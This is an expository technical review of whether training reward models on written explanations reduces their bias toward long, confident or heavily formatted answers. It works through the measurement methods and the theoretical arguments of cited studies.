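# Whether training reward models on explanations reduces their bias toward long, confident and heavily formatted answers

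## Reward models, written reasons and the biases at issue

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers want the language model to give answers that people like, but people are too slow and expensive to read every answer it produces in training. So developers collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use it to grade answers from then on. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

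The judgments are usually preference comparisons. An annotator, sometimes a language model, sees one prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Most datasets record which answer was chosen but not why.

Reward models trained only on such choices are known to favor answers that are long, confident or full of bullet points and bold type. Several groups of researchers claim that also training on the reasons for each choice reduces this bias. It could also make the bias worse, since a reason may favor length under another name, such as thoroughness.

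### From comparisons to a score

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) divides RLHF into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers so that it follows instructions. They then draw pairs of answers from it, have annotators rank the answers in each pair, and train a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

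The classic reward model is a scalar one, meaning that it outputs only a number. To make it, developers take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer, which would predict the next word, and put in a small layer that produces a single score r for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

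P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is about 73%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's actual choice. This loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, in which case the correction raises B's score and lowers A's. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because only the gap enters the formula.

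Developers use the trained reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Best-of-N selection involves no further training. The language model writes N answers to the same prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. With either method, users will see more of the kinds of answers that the reward model overrates.

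### How a shortcut gets in

A label records which answer won but not which of its properties made it win, so a model can lower its loss by using any property that correlates with winning.

If annotators chose the longer answer in 70 of 100 comparisons, perhaps because longer answers tended to be more complete, a model that only compares lengths can score the longer answer 0.85 higher. The formula then gives the longer answer a 70% chance of being chosen, and the average loss is 0.61, against 0.69 for a model that guesses at random. Length is also far easier to detect in a text than correctness. A model that also uses the content will do better, but it will still rely partly on length as long as length helps predict choices that it would get wrong from the content alone. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes an answer good, is called a shortcut.

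Real preference datasets show the skew in this example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work by Singhal and colleagues for the finding that longer answers are systematically over-represented among the chosen ones. In an early demonstration of the effect on reward models, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), Shen, Zheng and colleagues trained a reward model on a public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They had it score 4,000 answers from a fine-tuned language model and found that the scores rose strongly with length. They describe length as a confounder, meaning that it varies together with the things that make an answer good, so the reward model cannot easily tell the two apart. They also point out that the fault can go unnoticed because held-out comparisons from the same dataset have the same skew, so relying on length works there too. Relying on length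 stops working once reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward answers unlike those in the data.

### Length bias and style bias

Length bias is a tendency to score longer answers higher than their quality justifies. Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. One answer is "100 °C," and another is "Water, like other liquids, boils when it becomes hot enough, and at sea level the temperature at which water boils is 100 °C, so the answer to the question is 100 °C." The second answer adds nothing useful to the first, so a reward model that scores it higher shows length bias.

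Style bias is the same fault as length bias, except that the reward model favors formatting, a confident tone or a similar surface feature instead of length. Suppose a user asks how many bones a human hand has. One answer reads "I believe it's 27, if you count the wrist." The other, under a bold heading, reads "There are definitely **25** bones in the hand." The first answer is correct. A reward model that scores the second higher because of its heading and confident tone has a style bias, which in this case leaves the user with the wrong answer.

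Researchers define reward models' biases in different ways. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold type. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines length bias as a preference for either longer or shorter answers regardless of quality, and lists verbosity (needless detail and repetition) separately. Including both directions is useful because reward models can err either way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that a reward model built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, rewarded verbosity on school mathematics questions, while state-of-the-art reward models can overcorrect and penalise it.

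The same work describes an unbiased reward model as one in which length alone does not change the score when correctness is held fixed, so padding never makes a wrong answer score higher than a right one. Such a model can still favor longer answers to questions that need them, so controlled comparisons are needed to distinguish bias from a sound preference for fuller answers.

### Where the reasons go

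A rationale is a written explanation of why one answer is preferable to another. Many researchers call it a "critique", especially when it discusses a single answer. Such text can enter reward modeling at four places, which differ in whether the text is used in scoring.

A generative judge is a language model that gives its verdict as text, and it usually learns to write its reasons first. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, built one named Con-J, which outputs a rationale field followed by a field naming the better answer. They had a language model judge each comparison eight times, then trained it to favour judgments whose verdict matched the human label over those whose verdict did not, training on the rationales as well as the verdicts. When all eight judgments gave the same verdict, they told the model which answer to favour and had it argue for that answer.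 Con-J also uses its reasons when scoring, since the rationale is already in its context when it produces the verdict.

Reasons can also come after the verdict. A language model writes from left to right, so a justification that follows the score can affect it only through training, by having shaped the model's weights. *R3* (2025) uses both orders in the same training text, with a long reasoning trace before the score and a short justification after it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a model explain preferences that a separate reward model has already shown, and instructs it not to say which answer is better. The prompt lists unnecessary length, formatting and confidence among the possible causes.

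However, a rationale that appears before the verdict may have been written by a model that already knew the correct label. Mahan and colleagues also tried training a judge on rationales produced this way. The judge did well on comparisons like those in its training data but scored below the untrained language model on RewardBench, a standard test made up of comparisons with a known better answer. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the rationales were too unlike what the judge would have written itself.

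In another design the rationale is an extra training target beside the preference loss. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add a term for it:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − γ · log P(rationale | prompt, A preferred to B)

The left-hand term is the Bradley-Terry loss from above. The other rewards the model for assigning the rationale a high probability, given the prompt and the known outcome, and γ sets its weight. After training, scoring two answers requires only r, not a rationale. However, Just and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Their r is implicit in how much more probable an answer has become since training began. Their results therefore describe a language model's own answers and apply to reward models only by analogy.

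Finally, the reasons can be input to a scalar reward model. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, keep the layer that writes text and add a layer that outputs a score. They first fine-tune the model on critiques from a much larger one, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. They then replace those critiques with the model's own and train the scoring layer on prompt, answer and critique together, keeping a term for critique writing in the loss. At scoring time, the model writes a critique and uses it as input for the score. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, use a similar method without the larger model, and *MM-RLHF* (2025) trains the critiques on human annotations. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, instead had other language models write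 a critique of each answer and added it to the reward model's input during both training and testing.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, observe that developers still mostly train generative judges on the final verdict alone. Nobody has checked the reasoning that such a judge writes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, add that a verdict has only two possible values, so a judge can easily reach the right one with a bad critique, and training will then reinforce the critique too. Lai and colleagues illustrate this with a user who froze during a presentation. The judge rightly picks the sympathetic answer over the clinical one, but does so because the sympathetic answer has a bulleted list.

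### Three comparisons that run together

A paper that reports a benefit from written reasons may have compared models trained with and without them, models that do and do not write them at test time, or generative judges and scalar reward models. Only the first comparison addresses whether training on explanations reduces bias, but many experiments change two or all three of these factors at once.

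| Comparison | Learning from reasons differs | Writing reasons at test time differs | Kind of model differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge with and without written reasoning (Mahan and colleagues) | no | yes | no |
| Generative judge without reasoning, against scalar model (Mahan and colleagues) | no | no | yes |
| Critique-out-Loud against classic scalar model (Ankner and colleagues) | yes | yes | no |
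| Con-J with and without rationales (Ye and colleagues) | yes | yes | no |
| Con-J against scalar model (Ye and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge with supervised reasons, against verdict-only training (Lai and colleagues) | yes | no | no |

The other two contrasts can have large effects by themselves. Mahan and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with no training as a judge to reason before choosing, and took a majority vote over 32 attempts. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 60.6% to 75.2% without any training on rationales. They also trained a scalar model and a generative judge, neither of which wrote any reasoning, on comparisons of mathematics, code and logic. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the scalar model did worse than chance, while the generative judge reached 70.8%.

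Given effects of that size, the cause of the 4.65 to 5.84 percentage point gain that Ankner and colleagues report for Critique-out-Loud on RewardBench is unclear. Some of it may come from what the model learned from the critiques, and some from the extra computation of writing a critique before every score. The Con-J comparison has the same problem, because the version without rationales was not trained on them and did not write them when tested.

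Lai and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of learning from explanations. They train two judges from the same language model with the same settings, and both write reasons. One is rewarded for a correct verdict, the other only if the verdict is correct and its reasons also match a reference explanation. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses nearly the same design, multiplying a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, Gemini-3-Pro, a far stronger model than the judges, wrote or compiled the reference explanations, so any advantage for the judge trained on them could come partly from the stronger model's ability and not only from having reasons to learn from.

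### Two opposed expectations

Just and colleagues use individual comparisons to argue that explanations could help. A longer answer may be preferred in one comparison because it is comprehensive, and a shorter answer in another because it is concise. A model trained only on preference labels has to infer what the preferred answers have in common, and it may infer the wrong feature. A sentence of explanation would identify the right one. There are also formal versions of this argument.

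Explanations often praise thoroughness and detail, and the easiest way to look thorough is to write more. Mahan and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean, and one answer names two while the other names three. The untrained judge reasons at length and picks the answer with three species, calling it more comprehensive and more detailed. After training on its own reasoning, checked against labels, the same model still writes that the shorter answer "lacks depth and detail", but chooses it because it does what the user asked. A reward model trained on rationales like the untrained judge's would learn from text that explicitly favors longer answers. Written grading criteria can also favor length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues on training against rubrics. In those rubrics, criteria that check whether something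 is present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers to the same prompt tended to satisfy more of them.

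## How to tell a length bias from a preference for better answers

Testing either expectation requires a measure of length bias. How strongly scores rise with length is not a valid measure, because longer answers may also be better. If the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, a flawless judge will choose it 70 times without considering length.

Human choices are just as ambiguous. In preference datasets, annotators pick longer answers more often than shorter ones, but they may want the extra information rather than the extra words. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) told a language model to make answers longer and change nothing else. A majority of annotators preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of those pairs. The two findings come from different sets of answers, so they are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that people like long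 answers mainly for what they usually contain.

### Sorting the pairs by length

One control is to test a judge only on pairs whose answers are about equally long. Length can't help the judge choose between them, so a good result shows that it can recognise quality by other means. This doesn't show that the judge is unbiased, because even one that strongly favours length can do well when the worse answer is never much longer than the better one. Matched pairs may also be harder to judge than ordinary ones, and their answers can still differ in formatting or tone.

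A more informative control keeps all the pairs and reports accuracy separately for those whose better answer is longer and those whose better answer is shorter. Here are two imaginary judges:

| Judge | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter | Test set with 80% longer better answers | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 60% | 84% | 75% |
| Y | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% |

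On the skewed test set, X scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%, six points more than Y. On the balanced set, X scores 75%, three points less than Y. X scores higher than Y on any test set where the better answer is longer in more than 60% of pairs.

Counting how often each judge picks the longer answer would not reveal X's length bias either. On the skewed set, X picks the longer answer correctly in 72% of pairs and wrongly in another 8%. The total of 80% matches the share of pairs in which the longer answer is better. Y picks the longer answer in only 67% of pairs, so Y looks like the faulty judge.

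The gap between X's two accuracies still doesn't prove bias, because pairs with a shorter better answer might be harder to judge, for instance if the longer answer is fuller but contains a small error. The split also depends on labels that are free of length bias. If annotators sometimes chose an answer because it was longer, an unbiased judge will disagree with them on those pairs and appear biased toward short answers. Labels from unit tests or known solutions avoid this problem, but they exist mostly for code and mathematics.

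### Regression within a question

A regression uses the full range of lengths instead of two groups. In a simple version, each answer's score is a sum:

score = question effect + writer effect + b · log₂(length) + remainder

The question effect accounts for some questions getting longer answers and higher scores than others. The writer effect does the same for the language model that wrote the answer. Since the logarithm is to base 2, b is the change in score associated with doubling the length.

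*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate of this type for medical answers. Eight language models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that US physicians had submitted to the clinical platform OpenEvidence. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, in random order and with the models' names removed. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and then ranked the eight answers.

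When the same judge ranked answers to the same question, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.43) and scored 0.59 points higher on the rubric, after controlling for the writer and the answer's position in the list. Judges' tendency to favor their own answers, the study's main subject, amounted to 1.22 places. In a second dataset of 200 simulated consultations, doubling the length went with a gain of 1.66 to 3.00 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges read.

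These figures rule out the possibility that the association arises because some questions call for long answers, one strong model is wordy, or long answers came first in the list. But the regression does not show whether the longer answers deserved their rankings. A model may write more than usual on questions it can answer well, and completeness was one of the five criteria. Ansari and colleagues leave open whether added detail, needless verbosity or both explain the result, and their planned comparison with physicians' ratings is unfinished. Their judges are also prompted general-purpose language models, not reward models trained on preferences.

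Adding an independent quality rating to the regression would help separate length bias from a preference for better answers. But if the rating is noisy, the length term will pick up some of the quality that the rating misses.

Length-controlled win rates apply the same idea to contests between two language models. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, credits them to Dubois and colleagues. In their simplest form, an analyst fits the chance that A's answer beats B's,

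P(A wins) = sigmoid(a + b · length difference)

and then sets the length difference to zero. Say a is 0.2, b is 0.4 per doubling, and A's answers are typically twice as long as B's. A wins about 65% of the contests, but its length-controlled win rate is sigmoid(0.2), or about 55%.

Lowering A's win rate by ten points, to 55%, is fair if A was padding its answers, but not if the extra length carried useful content. The adjustment is also unreliable when A nearly always writes more than B, because few comparisons are then between equally long answers and the 55% is mostly extrapolation. The adjusted win rate evaluates the models that wrote the answers, so a reward model's own bias needs a separate test.

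### Adding padding and removing content

Longer answers usually contain more content, and sorting or regression can't fully separate length from content. A counterfactual rewrite tries to separate them by changing one feature of an existing answer. If nothing else changes, that feature must have caused any change in the score. Some benchmarks summarise such tests as a bias sensitivity rate, the share of a judge's initially correct verdicts that become wrong when a surface feature is added to favour the worse answer.

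Testing for length bias requires two kinds of rewrite, one that cuts half of an answer's content and one that only adds padding. A judge that always picks the longer text will pass the first test by choosing the complete answer, and only the padding test will expose it. The first test is still needed to catch a judge that always picks the shorter text.

Soumik ran a padding test and a removal test on five language models that served as judges. For the padding test, a language model expanded 50 answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to 1. For the removal test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and the judge should prefer the original.

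On the padding test, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, all favoring the longer answer. GPT-4o was near zero at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter answer at −0.12. On the removal test, all five chose the complete answer in at least 88% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in every pair, so it can detect missing content even though it favors padded answers.

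In 16 of the 50 padding pairs, the "expanded" answer came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so the original counts as the longer answer in them. The samples are also small. On 25 removal pairs, the difference between 88% and 100% is three verdicts. Newer models have since superseded all five judges.

The same dataset has a control for formatting, which pairs an answer in Markdown (the markup that produces headings, bullets and bold type) with the same content in plain prose. Soumik showed each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first answer would not be mistaken for a preference about formatting. On 30 of these pairs, four of the five judges chose Markdown between 73% and 97% of the time. Two human annotators, one of them Soumik, chose it 57% of the time. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so the human figure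 is needed to tell how much of the judges' preference was excessive. That figure is weak evidence, however, because it comes from only two people, who agreed on just 53% of the pairs.

### Why rewriting twice helps

Language models are not good at changing only one attribute of a text. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a deliberately trivial attribute, whether a film review starts with a vowel. One review started with a vowel and was full of typing errors, and a reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, but also corrected the typing errors without being asked. The score rose to −5.6, and that two-point rise can't be attributed to the first letter alone.

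The Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE) corrects for this by rewriting a text twice and comparing the two rewrites, leaving out the original. When GPT-4o rewrote the review a second time so that it again began with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites reflect the way GPT-4o writes, so the difference between their scores is zero, as it should be. To measure the effect of length, one would shorten a long answer, lengthen the short version again, and compare the scores of those two texts.

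Reber and colleagues tested RATE, the double-rewriting method, in two cases where they knew the right answer was near zero. In the first, they added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel. As they increased the share of misspelled words, estimates from the original reviews and from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed close to it. In the second, they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and selected film reviews so that the long ones were increasingly positive. A plain comparison of long and short reviews was highly sensitive to this selection, while the RATE estimate again stayed near zero.

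Rewriting twice is certain to work only if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score without interacting with the attribute under study. Correcting typos fits the first condition well, since GPT-4o does it whichever way it is rewriting. When the attribute is length, however, the model tends to add facts as it lengthens an answer and remove them as it shortens one. The two rewrites can then differ in content as well as length, and rewriting twice does not cancel that difference.

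Reber and colleagues applied RATE to released reward models and estimated a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers gave. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Their result is a good reason to discount purely correlational evidence, including graphs of score against length. But it doesn't rule out a remaining bias, since a study that used double rewriting still found one.

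### Comparing the model's choices with people's

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj and colleagues, tested length bias with 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares language models. GPT-4o answered each question, made the answer longer, and then made the long version shorter again. The long version and the re-shortened one formed the test pair. Three crowdworkers judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models with roughly 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, scored the same pairs.

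The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 33.7% for people. Rewriting an answer to make it longer can also add real information. In the study's example, a sentence on the benefits of exercise gains a recommended 30 minutes a day and a remark about the stress hormone cortisol. Comparing reward models with people partly addresses this problem, because both judged the same texts. The annotators could see any useful facts that lengthening added, and they still mostly chose the shorter version.

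The human figures also change how to interpret the other features in the study. The models chose the more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, so the high rate does not by itself indicate an extreme style bias. The models chose the version with more technical jargon only 47.5% of the time, but this still suggests a bias, because people chose it 20.9% of the time.

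Human judgments are noisy, though. On the 89 length pairs where one answer won a majority, the annotators' agreement rate was 71.9%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so they were unanimous on only about 16% of those pairs. Disagreement among the annotators must therefore account for part of the study's headline figure, that reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases across five features. The gap between 60.1% and 33.7% is more reliable, because random voting would pull the human figure toward 50% and the sampling error on 89 pairs is about ten points either way.

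The study cannot show whether the annotators were right. Crowdworkers may overlook a detail that an expert would value. Short English questions also seldom need long answers, so the result is weak evidence about requests that do, such as one for a full treatment plan.

### A grid of styles

RM-Bench combines rewriting with the split by length. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, start from a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt, usually from the same language model, so that the two do not differ in style to begin with. Each answer then appears in three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

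| Correct answer | Against concise wrong answer | Against detailed wrong answer | Against detailed wrong answer with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

Style favors the correct answer in the easy cells, neither answer in the normal cells, and the wrong answer in the hard cells. A judge with no ability and no bias would score 50% in every cell. There are as many easy cells as hard ones, so the average works like the balanced test set on which Y beat X.

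In one example, a reward model scored explanations of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about quantum superposition. The correct explanation got 4.48, and a version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" got almost the same score, 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct explanation's.

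The hard cells attract the most attention, and models newer than those Liu and colleagues tested still score low on them. In *BiasReducer*, five scalar reward models scored between 44.6% and 60.0%. But a high score on the hard cells doesn't prove that a model is unbiased. Among the twenty best models in the original evaluation, the one with the highest hard score, 69.4%, scored only 57.5% on the easy cells. It seems to have had the opposite bias, against detail. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is the better measure because its sign shows the direction of the bias.

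The grid doesn't fully hold content fixed. GPT-4o produced the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, and a summary leaves things out. In the safety questions, the correct answers shrink from an average of 172 tokens (word fragments) to 25. If a reward model scores a detailed answer with one error above a bare correct summary, that may be a mistake, but length alone isn't necessarily the cause. The normal cells don't match length exactly either. In the chat questions, the detailed correct answers average 351 tokens and the detailed wrong ones 406.

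### What a fair test of explanations needs

An experimenter should train two copies of the same base model on the same labelled comparisons, include the reasons in only one copy's training, and have either both copies or neither write reasons at test time. Writing reasons at test time can affect length bias as well as accuracy. In Soumik's padding test, requiring a step-by-step analysis before the verdict raised GPT-4o's score from −0.04 to +0.26 without any training, and none of the five judges scored lower.

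The experimenter then needs at least one control that separates length from quality. Accuracy split by which answer is longer works if the labels rest on something more objective than raters' taste. Padded answers work if they are combined with a removal test, since otherwise a model that had merely learned to dislike long answers would appear unbiased. Overall accuracy on an ordinary test set does not separate length from quality. If training on reasons turned judge X into judge Y, accuracy on the skewed set would fall from 84% to 78%, and the experimenter would conclude that the reasons had done harm. If reasons that praise thoroughness turned Y into X, the same test would show a six-point gain.

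## Theoretical arguments that reasons discourage shortcuts

There are two formal arguments that training on explanations will make a reward model rely less on shortcuts. Ye and colleagues, who built the judge Con-J, argue that writing a reason before the verdict weakens the effect of biased data on the verdict. Just and colleagues derive a bound on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data, and the bound can be lower for a model trained with rationales. Both arguments depend on what the rationales contain.

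### A verdict that passes through a reason

Con-J writes a reason and then a verdict, so the probability of a verdict is a sum over all the reasons it might write:

P(verdict | input) = sum over reasons of P(verdict | reason, input) · P(reason | input)

Suppose the longer of two answers is wrong. A judge writes "the longer answer is more thorough" 80% of the time, and then picks that answer with probability 0.95. The other 20% of the time, it writes "the longer answer contains an error", and then picks that answer with probability 0.05. Overall, it picks the longer answer 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of the time. If it wrote the second reason 80% of the time instead, it would pick the longer answer 23% of the time.

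This formula holds for every judge that writes a reason first, including the one that is wrong 77% of the time. To get from the formula to a claim about bias, Ye and colleagues need the reasons to be less biased than the verdicts. They write the training loss as

loss = −log P(verdict | input) − log P(reason | input)

and argue that the second term regularises the model, meaning that it narrows the range of solutions that training can settle on. The model has to find features that predict the reason as well as the verdict, and the bias supposedly affects the reason less, because the verdict depends only on the annotators' labels. They offer no proof of this. Con-J did resist planted biases better with reasons than without them, but that doesn't show that the reasons themselves were less biased.

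Con-J's reasons could be just as biased, because its training favors judgments whose verdict matches the label. Suppose an annotator chose a long, wrong answer over a short, correct one. A judgment that favors the short answer because the long one contains an error counts as bad, while a judgment that favors the long answer because it is more detailed counts as good. Training then makes the model more likely to cite detail and less likely to cite errors. When Ye and colleagues told the model which answer to argue for, its reasons followed the label too.

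The assumption is more plausible when the labels are correct and merely happen to favor length. A good judgment can then cite correctness or detail, and the untrained model's habits determine how often it cites each. One of Con-J's published judgments cites both. The question asked for the date 30 days before 12 August 2021. Con-J preferred "13 July", which came with an explanation, to a bare "12 July", because the first answer was more detailed and its date arithmetic was correct. It's unclear which of these mattered. (Ye and colleagues mark the verdict as incorrect, although 13 July is the right date.)

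Selecting judgments by verdict alone can make the reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues rewarded a 14-billion-parameter judge only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, rose from 74.1% to 75.5%. But the share of its correct verdicts whose reasons did not match a reference explanation also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding the judge only when both the verdict and the reasons were right lowered that share to 29.2%. In an 8-billion-parameter judge, rewarding verdicts alone lowered the share slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%. These results are only indirect evidence about Con-J, because a mismatched reason isn't necessarily about style and Lai and colleagues used a different training method.

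### A different loss in training

Ye and colleagues don't train Con-J with the loss in their argument. They use direct preference optimisation on pairs of whole judgments, one good and one bad:

loss = −log sigmoid(η · [gain(good judgment) − gain(bad judgment)])

Here a judgment's gain is the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began, and η is a scaling constant. Because a judgment consists of a reason and a verdict, its gain is the sum of their gains. Training can lower this loss by making the good reason more likely, making the bad reason less likely, or changing the probabilities of the verdicts. The loss depends only on the difference between the two judgments' gains, so it can fall without the good reason becoming probable, whereas the second term of the argument's loss requires the good reason to become probable.

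Con-J's full loss includes a term that rewards the model for giving good judgments a high probability, but its weight is one millionth. When Ye and colleagues trained a judge with this term alone, it was right on 54.6% of text-creation pairs, compared with 53.6% for the untrained model and 72.4% for Con-J. The part of the loss that resembles the argument therefore seems to contribute very little to Con-J's accuracy. Contrasting good judgments with bad ones may also protect against bias, but that would need a separate argument.

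In the conference version, *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (2025), Ye, Li and colleagues change the verdict term to P(verdict | reason, input) and drop the claim that the bias affects reasons less. They claim only that learning to predict the reason has a regularising effect. That is easier to defend, but it no longer explains why the effect would reduce length bias. If length predicts the reason, learning to predict the reason will push the model toward relying on length.

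### Staying close to the pretrained model

Ye and colleagues have another argument, which concerns the pretrained language model that a judge starts from. Fine-tuning tends to leave a model near its starting weights, and they represent this as a penalty:

loss = data loss + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Ye and colleagues analyze training that holds a model's weights near their pretrained values. They assume that some ideal weights would judge every pair correctly, and that pretrained weights are closer to this ideal than random ones. Their model, Con-J, still learns by writing text, as in pretraining, whereas a scalar reward model learns a different task and its scoring layer starts from random weights. The scalar model therefore benefits less from pretraining and is more sensitive to biases in the preference data.

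This argument doesn't depend on reasons, because a generative judge that outputs only the number of the better answer starts from the same weights and should get the same protection. The argument also assumes that the pretrained model already has good judgment. Some of the language models in Soumik's padding test preferred padded answers without any training as judges, and staying close to their original weights would preserve that preference.

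In the conference version, Ye and colleagues tested this argument by planting a link between format and preference in a third of the training data, then comparing Con-J with a scalar model on test pairs where the link was reversed. Con-J's starting model, before training, was already right on 85.6% of the pairs where Con-J did better than the scalar model, and on 49.8% of those where it did worse. Con-J's advantage therefore came largely on pairs that its starting model could already judge. But a fine-tuned model usually shares many of its starting model's strengths, so this pattern is weak evidence of any special protection against bias.

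### A bound on generalisation error

Just and colleagues compare two models that predict which of two answers an annotator prefers. Both are given the prompt and the answers, and one is also given a rationale. Their theorem is about each model's generalisation error, the average gap between its loss on n training examples and its expected loss on new examples from the same source.

In their notation, S is the prompt with its two answers, Z is the preference label, R is the rationale and θ is the trained model's weights. The entropy H(R|Z) measures how uncertain the rationale is once the label is known. The mutual information I(θ;S|Z) measures how much the weights reveal about the training prompts and answers once the labels are known.

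Theorem 1 has two conditions:

- H(R|Z) ≤ η₁ and H(Z|R) ≤ η₂, with both limits small. The label almost determines the rationale, and the rationale almost determines the label.
- I(θ;S|Z,R) ≤ δ, with δ small, for the model trained with rationales. Its weights hold little information about the prompts and answers beyond what the labels and rationales already contain.

The theorem also assumes that the loss is σ-subgaussian, which means that values far from its average are rare, with σ measuring its spread. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

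error with rationales ≤ √( (2σ²/n) · [I(θ;Z) + δ + η₁] )

error without rationales ≤ √( (2σ²/n) · [I(θ;Z) + I(θ;S|Z)] )

The proof divides the information that the weights contain about the training data into three parts, which come from the labels, the rationales, and the prompts and answers. For the model trained with rationales, η₁ and δ limit the last two parts. Just and colleagues expect I(θ;Z) to be similar for both models, so rationales lower the bound when δ + η₁ is less than I(θ;S|Z). The idea is that a model without rationales has to work out from the texts why some answers were preferred, and learns irrelevant details as it does so.

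Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and the loss lies between 0 and 1, so that σ can be 0.5. Let I(θ;Z) be 50 for both models, I(θ;S|Z) be 130, η₁ be 30 and δ be negligible, all in natural-logarithm units. The bound is then 0.2 with rationales and 0.3 without. Because these are only upper limits, the theorem would still hold if rationales made generalisation worse, for example if the actual errors were 0.15 with rationales and 0.05 without.

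### Why the bound says little about shortcuts

The theorem also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data. Suppose the longer answer wins 80% of the time in both the training data and the new examples. A model that only compares lengths is then right 80% of the time on each, so its generalisation error is about zero. Its accuracy would drop to 50% on a test set with as many shorter winners as longer ones, but the theorem doesn't cover such a change in the data.

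The model in the theorem also receives a rationale with every new example, whereas the trained model in Just and colleagues' experiments scores answers without one. This makes the condition on δ awkward, because a model can learn little from the answers themselves if a rationale always identifies the better one, but a reward model in use has no rationale. Just and colleagues justify the condition only in part. They show that a model can predict labels well from informative rationales, but this doesn't mean that training will stop it from also using length.

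The condition on H(R|Z) is the most problematic for explanations. The rationale "Answer A is better" satisfies it perfectly, because the label and the rationale determine each other, but it explains nothing. Real explanations vary much more. The bound depends on information about the whole training set, so an η₁ of 30 allows each of the 1,000 rationales only 0.03 units of variation. A free choice between two equally likely phrasings adds 0.69 units per rationale, or 693 in total. That would raise the bound with rationales from 0.2 to 0.61, twice the bound without them.

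Some of this variation is useful, as an exact identity shows:

H(R|Z) = I(R;S|Z) + H(R|S,Z)

The first term on the right measures how much the rationale reveals about the particular prompt and answers. The second measures variation in the rationale that the prompt and answers don't explain, such as word choice. Rationales that point out a wrong date in one pair and a wrong unit in another have a large first term, but the theorem counts both terms against a rationale. It therefore favors generic rationales, which may only name a style.

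Just and colleagues found that a model learned faster from general rationales than from detailed ones, and they see this as support for their theory. They suggest that general rationales share features across examples, such as clarity, conciseness and directness, but these are mostly features of style. In the dataset they used, the preferred answers were also shorter on average than the rejected ones (784 characters versus 978), so a model could often predict "concise" from length alone.

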